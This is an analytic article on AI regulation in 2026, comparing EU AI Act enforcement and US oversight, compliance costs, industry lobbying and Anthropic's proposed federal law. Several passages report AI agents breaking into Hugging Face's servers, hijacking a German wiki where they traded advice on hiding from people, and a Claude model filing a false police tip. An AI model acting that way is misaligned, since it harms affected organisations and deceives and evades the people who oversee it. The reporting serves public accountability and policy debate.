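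OpenAI filed a formal incident report about the German wiki. A Commission spokesman confirmed this but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay". The company's leadership had known about the case for weeks before confirming it publicly. Nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting behaviour that is alarming but does no such damage.

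The law is least clear about models that stay inside a company. The Commission's guidelines cover some internal use and treat the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, which helps the Commission argue that a provider's duties begin before release. But neither rule fits well when the model is a research prototype that never serves a customer, as OpenAI's main model was.

### Did the EU learn of the attack from a blog?

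Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to an August report. But Commission officials had told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

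Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI made the connection only a day before its announcement, so it can't have given the Commission much more than a day's notice of its own role. Hugging Face had described the attack on its website on 16 July, so a company blog did come first, although it did not name OpenAI. Benifei is a member of Parliament, and the Commission may not have told him what it knew.

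His broader complaint has held up well. Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and according to ECO, the Commission still had to ask which models were behind the incidents.

The Commission's first public response was also slow. On 30 July, Soares quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as saying Europe had met the attack with "silence". After the wiki case, Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the Parliament's AI working group with Benifei, said that the Act already lets the Commission deal with the risks from agents and that the Commission should use it. He also called for more staff at the AI Office, according to Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората*.

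Benifei and three colleagues also see a gap in liability. The EU has shelved planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm their tools cause, The New Indian Express reports. If a model breaks into a company's servers, reporting the incident to the AI Office does not compensate that company.

### What American authorities knew and did

No federal statute specifically required OpenAI or Anthropic to report what their models had done. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had told the White House or any federal agency. The FBI declined to comment. Some law enforcement agency knew about the attack from Hugging Face's report, but at first it did not know whose models were responsible.

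CAISI may have known more, but its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies have to report accidents in their own tests. Its voluntary advice to notify the government of such incidents came only in October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack.

In October, shortly after signing the White House Accord, Anthropic briefed the White House on cases involving federal, state and local agencies and notified each agency, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

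State officials moved about as fast as the EU. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of 24 August, the same week the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers. Other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The subpoena shows that a state can demand evidence without waiting for a dedicated AI regulator, though investigating one company does not replace regular reports from all developers.

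Members of Congress had less success. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. In a follow-up letter published by Casar's office, members told Anthropic that its "unwillingness" to provide the information they had requested was "deeply concerning". Unlike the AI Office, individual members can't compel a company to answer.

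A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". A lawsuit could also reveal internal documents, but usually long after the authorities could have used them to stop an attack.

### Why California's law did not fill the gap

California's SB 53 can apply to a very large model from the start of training, even if the developer never releases it. In this respect, it suits the Hugging Face case better than the AI Act does. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither.

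The German wiki case comes closer to the law's rule on models that deceive their developer, because the agents there exchanged advice on hiding from people, according to Dnes.bg. But the rule also requires that the deception made a catastrophe more likely, and it would be difficult to show that messages on an old programming site had that effect. McCandlish suggested that the law's compute threshold may have excluded the Hugging Face case anyway.

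Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in separate guidance, how developers should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. OpenAI has promised its own framework for deciding when to disclose unintended model behavior.

Clearer rules would help only once somebody has noticed a problem. Outside researchers exposed the wiki case, and Hugging Face raised the alarm about the incident that affected it. An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which Help Net Security describes as also open to contractors, could help insiders report such problems.

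## How have researchers, companies and politicians judged the two approaches?

Critics of the AI Act mostly call it expensive, slow and weakly enforced. Critics of the American approach say that companies can ignore it and any president can redirect it. Few of these judgements are based on measurement. The most quoted figures for the cost of the AI Act come from two older estimates, and most of the evidence that either approach has changed a product comes from the product's maker.

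Scholars have mainly compared documents. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares the EU's rules with those of the United States, China and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It treats the EU's central institutions and technical standards as a possible template for other countries, but finds that the EU has limited means of dealing with breaches across borders. It finds that the United States has sector-specific rules, executive orders and voluntary guidelines instead of a single law. Such comparisons can show what an authority is entitled to do, but researchers would need data from inside companies to learn whether developers test their models differently because of the rules.

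### What compliance costs

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, but it did not measure either figure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both, attributing the €400,000 figure to Koh and colleagues (2024) and the 17% figure to Laurer and colleagues (2021).

Both figures are upper limits, and they can't describe the same small system. An overhead of 17% comes to €400,000 only for a fairly expensive product:

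€400,000 / 0.17 ≈ €2.35 million

If the toolmaker spent €300,000 developing its CV software, 17% would be €51,000, while an extra €400,000 would more than double its costs. The two papers also differ on whether the 17% is an addition to development costs or a share of the total. For a system that would otherwise cost €1 million, the extra cost would be €170,000 on the first reading and about €205,000 on the second.

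The 17% estimate also dates from the year of the Commission's first draft of the law, which had no rules for GPAI models, so it doesn't cover what a frontier developer spends on Article 55. Such a developer probably worries more about time than money. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, €400,000 is a negligible expense, but 20 business days of outside testing might well matter while a competitor prepares a launch.

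*Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs tempt companies to get around the Act's requirements, while heavy fines push them to obey its letter. It calls the result "avoision", a mixture of lawful avoidance and evasion. For example, a company might sell one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 so that later copies escape the high-risk rules.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that even with unlimited money, people working by hand could not bring future AI systems into line with the rules fast enough, so developers will need software that does it automatically. This is a prediction from a paper that proposes a new research field for such software.

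### The campaign to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, a month before the GPAI duties began, the heads of 46 companies asked the Commission to delay the Act for two years. *European companies call on EU to delay start of AI Act* (Gale, 2025) reported that they included the chief executives of Airbus, Carrefour, Philips and BNP Paribas. The group wanted a "clock-stop" on the rules for both GPAI models and high-risk systems, and warned that unclear and overlapping regulation could threaten Europe's competitiveness (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). These four companies mostly use AI in other kinds of business, so they probably had more to fear from the high-risk rules than from Article 55.

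Smaller technology firms made a narrower request in the European Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, asking the Commission to delay enforcement of the high-risk rules because the standards would not be ready in time.

The Commission at first refused a general grace period. In the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, civil society groups and academics urged it to keep refusing. They argued that the Act protects fundamental rights and consumers, and that a delay would postpone those protections.

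*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that standards and guidance were progressing slowly and that many national authorities were late. This supports the smaller firms' request better than the larger companies', because missing standards are a reason to wait for them but don't show that the law itself makes Europe less competitive.

The Commission later accepted the argument about timing. It said in its Omnibus proposal that the delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The final Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties for new GPAI models.

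Virkkunen still defends the Act as a "durable framework" that gives innovators legal certainty, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The claim was hard to make in August 2026, days after the EU had moved the dates for high-risk systems, but it is more convincing for GPAI models, whose dates stayed the same.

Conflicting rules can also be expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls harmonisation between jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. The American approach isn't necessarily cheaper for developers, because they follow one AI Act in 27 EU countries but may soon have to follow separate laws in California, New York and Illinois.

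### Models withheld from Europe

If the Act kept new models out of Europe, that would be more direct evidence of harm than a forecast about competitiveness. But a late launch is hard to attribute to one law, because data protection and competition rules can also delay a product.

The clearest interruption of access in 2026 came from the US export controls imposed in June on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Wilson Center traces them to reports from Anthropic's partners about ways to jailbreak the technology. A European bank that relied on one of these models would have lost access under the controls, whatever the AI Act required.

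### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration opposes international AI regulation because it expects such rules to hold back innovation. Trump has also called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen acknowledged the administration's opposition in a speech but replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She promised to keep seeking an international agreement. The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

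The threats have also been economic. Soares reported that after the Commission announced its fine for Google in July 2026, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so his warning does not show how he would respond to a penalty under the AI Act. But the Commission has little reason to expect a milder reaction if it fines an American AI developer.

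European officials have said they won't trade away their rules. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the EU "cannot transact on human rights" to placate the United States, according to Fortune (2025).

EU leaders may be less sure in private than in public. Uuk summarises a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of doing so if other countries did not follow. The newspaper called the Act a "cautionary tale" and said that shortages of staff and money, along with fears about competitiveness, had slowed it.

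Interviews are better evidence of officials' motives than speeches, but they can't isolate the effect of American threats. The standards for high-risk systems were late, so the Commission would have had a reason to postpone the rules for those systems under any US president.

### Which ages faster, a statute or an institute?

According to an analysis in Lawfare, many American AI bills treat the technology as static and uniform, so their definitions may not capture future models. The AI Act has a similar weakness. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that the Act's frontier rules cover "models" rather than "systems". If a company created a dangerous ability by linking several modest models with clever software, the AI Office would have to work out which model, if any, carried the extra duties.

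The Code of Practice can change without a new law, and so far it has stayed fairly up to date. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found that the Code's safety chapter covers several problems characteristic of AI agents, including models that adapt as they learn and models that collude with other AI systems.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), however, objects that the Code requires companies to set risk tiers and limits without explaining well enough how to use them to manage risk effectively. Replacing the Code's broad wording with more detailed instructions would help developers today, but the drafters would have to rewrite those instructions more often.

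Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, puts more of the blame on the Commission. He says its working methods are unsuited to such fast change and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports.

An institute without a statute can adapt by changing its work plan, but a new administration can rewrite that plan just as easily. The Wilson Center's audit of the AI Action Plan shows what executive action can achieve:

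| Status in August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had completed or partly implemented 61 of the 103 recommendations in about a year. Most of the evidence for this was guidance, announcements, requests for information and similar steps. A later president could abandon much of this without asking Congress. The center suggests that Congress could provide lasting authority and funding where executive action is not enough.

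But a statute alone would not protect the testing. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

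Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a CAISI team needs a month for each test:

releases per month = 5 / 2 = 2.5

Three testing teams could keep up with releases, but with two, one model in five would be released without a completed test. An administration that disliked the law could therefore weaken it with a hiring freeze, even if it lacked the votes in Congress to repeal it. The EU's AI Office has the same weakness, although developers' duties under the AI Act continue when nobody is free to check them.

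The institute also questioned the proposal's reliance on private assessors. It argued that because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

### Have developers changed what they do?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public, which is the best sign of the Act's influence. However, Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, describes those briefings as voluntary. The companies might have given the briefings without the Act, but they would have had less reason to keep a regular contact in Brussels.

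It is easier to measure whether companies publish summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes companies that received requests in August because they had published none. The duty had clearly not changed these companies' behaviour by then, but this doesn't show what share of providers complied or whether the requests later persuaded the others to publish.

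The Code's effect on frontier developers is harder to judge. Several had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so frameworks that now satisfy it might have been much the same without it.

A law can also lead a company to write a second document instead of changing what it does. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He concludes that the company will write one version for the law and another "for real" if necessary. A more charitable explanation is that a company may want to separate promises that a court can enforce from more ambitious goals. Either way, someone who read only the legal document could misunderstand how the company works.

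Christoph sees a similar danger in the EU, where companies might produce paperwork that meets the legal requirements but contains little useful safety information. He is more hopeful about active enforcement. He thinks online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

Changes made for the EU could also affect users elsewhere, because developers often sell the same model in many countries. If a company removed dangerous biology papers from its training data to satisfy the AI Office, an American user of that model would be safer too. The reports are harder to use outside the EU, because the full versions go only to the AI Office. Christoph points to an international network of testing bodies, including those of the EU and the United States, that is developing shared methods and documentation. This could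 let one regulator use another's results.

CAISI has the more concrete record of changing products, but the evidence comes from what Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own safeguards. Both companies have an interest in looking responsible, and they don't always separate CAISI's contribution from its British partner's. Still, they describe repairs they made, while the AI Office had not yet ordered any change to a model by early December.

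### The letter urging early enforcement

Shortly before the AI Office gained its full powers in August 2026, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen about models with systemic risk. Soares reports that they urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director also signed.

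They argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties when appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the small enforcement team to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She said cyber risks would be a good place to start, but the office should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

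The letter is expert opinion, and some of its signatories have a stake in the outcome. Bengio, for example, helped write the Code's safety chapter, so he would naturally want companies to take the Code seriously.

The office followed the advice on speed by sending its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. It only partly followed the advice on focus, because it also wrote to many companies about missing summaries of their training data. Touzet's six months end in early February 2027, so the first formal proceedings could still fall within them.

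### Amodei's outline for an American law

In the United States, some of the most detailed proposals for stricter rules come from Anthropic, a company those rules would regulate. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants development to slow enough for companies to manage it safely, but he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

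InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the proposals and what Anthropic already does. The last column adds the nearest European equivalent.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does or plans | Closest EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks from release and from internal training or use | Has begun internal assessments | Article 55 requires risk assessment, including during development |
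| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders | Works with outside testers | The Code normally calls for outside evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them | The Commission's evaluators can get similar access during an evaluation |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones | Plans to try 14 days | None |
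| Pacing | Let the government block training or use if safeguards fall behind capabilities | Delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks | The AI Office can order a model off the market |

The speed limit is the furthest from existing law. A developer that finished a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI faster than people can check the results.

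Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centres. These limits are his answer to the fear that China would overtake the United States if American development slowed, because a larger American lead would give companies more time to be careful.

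Other developers made related statements that week, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen also noted that Amodei had published his first call for oversight 11 weeks earlier and that no new law had followed.

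### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was asking for rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Sacks described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

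The argument depends on which companies the law covers. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $10 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Share spent on tests and audits |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |

Sacks would have a strong case if the law applied to all three companies. But if it exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, no covered company would pay more than 2%. Anthropic (2026) takes this approach in a legislative framework published in June. The framework would cover models capable of contributing to a catastrophe and use revenue and spending thresholds to limit the duties to very large developers.

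Exempting small companies creates another problem because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A broader exemption would answer Sacks's objection more fully but leave out more of these models.

Sacks had made a different argument in September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that they already have reason to make their products safer, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers avoid unpredictable models. He also claimed that METR, the evaluation group, has too many ties to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

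Anthropic's six-week delay supports part of this argument, since the company postponed its own training without a law requiring it. But the delay didn't oblige its competitors to do anything, and Amodei says that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. Sacks's complaint that the companies want regulation to replace product liability also doesn't fit the November outline, which explicitly keeps liability.

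Both men have interests in the dispute. Sacks speaks for an administration that has chosen voluntary oversight, and Amodei runs a company that would benefit if its rivals slowed down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

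Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports much of the outline but doubts that it has enough force. He argues that a company could choose to write a risk report that reveals little, and that embedded evaluators have not received all the access developers promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

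Sacks's position is not the only one in Washington. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration was reportedly considering an independent regulator in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate their own industry under government supervision. That month, members of Congress introduced a bill on testing before release and another that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.

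The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). With these majorities, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents, but passing legislation will be harder. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted.
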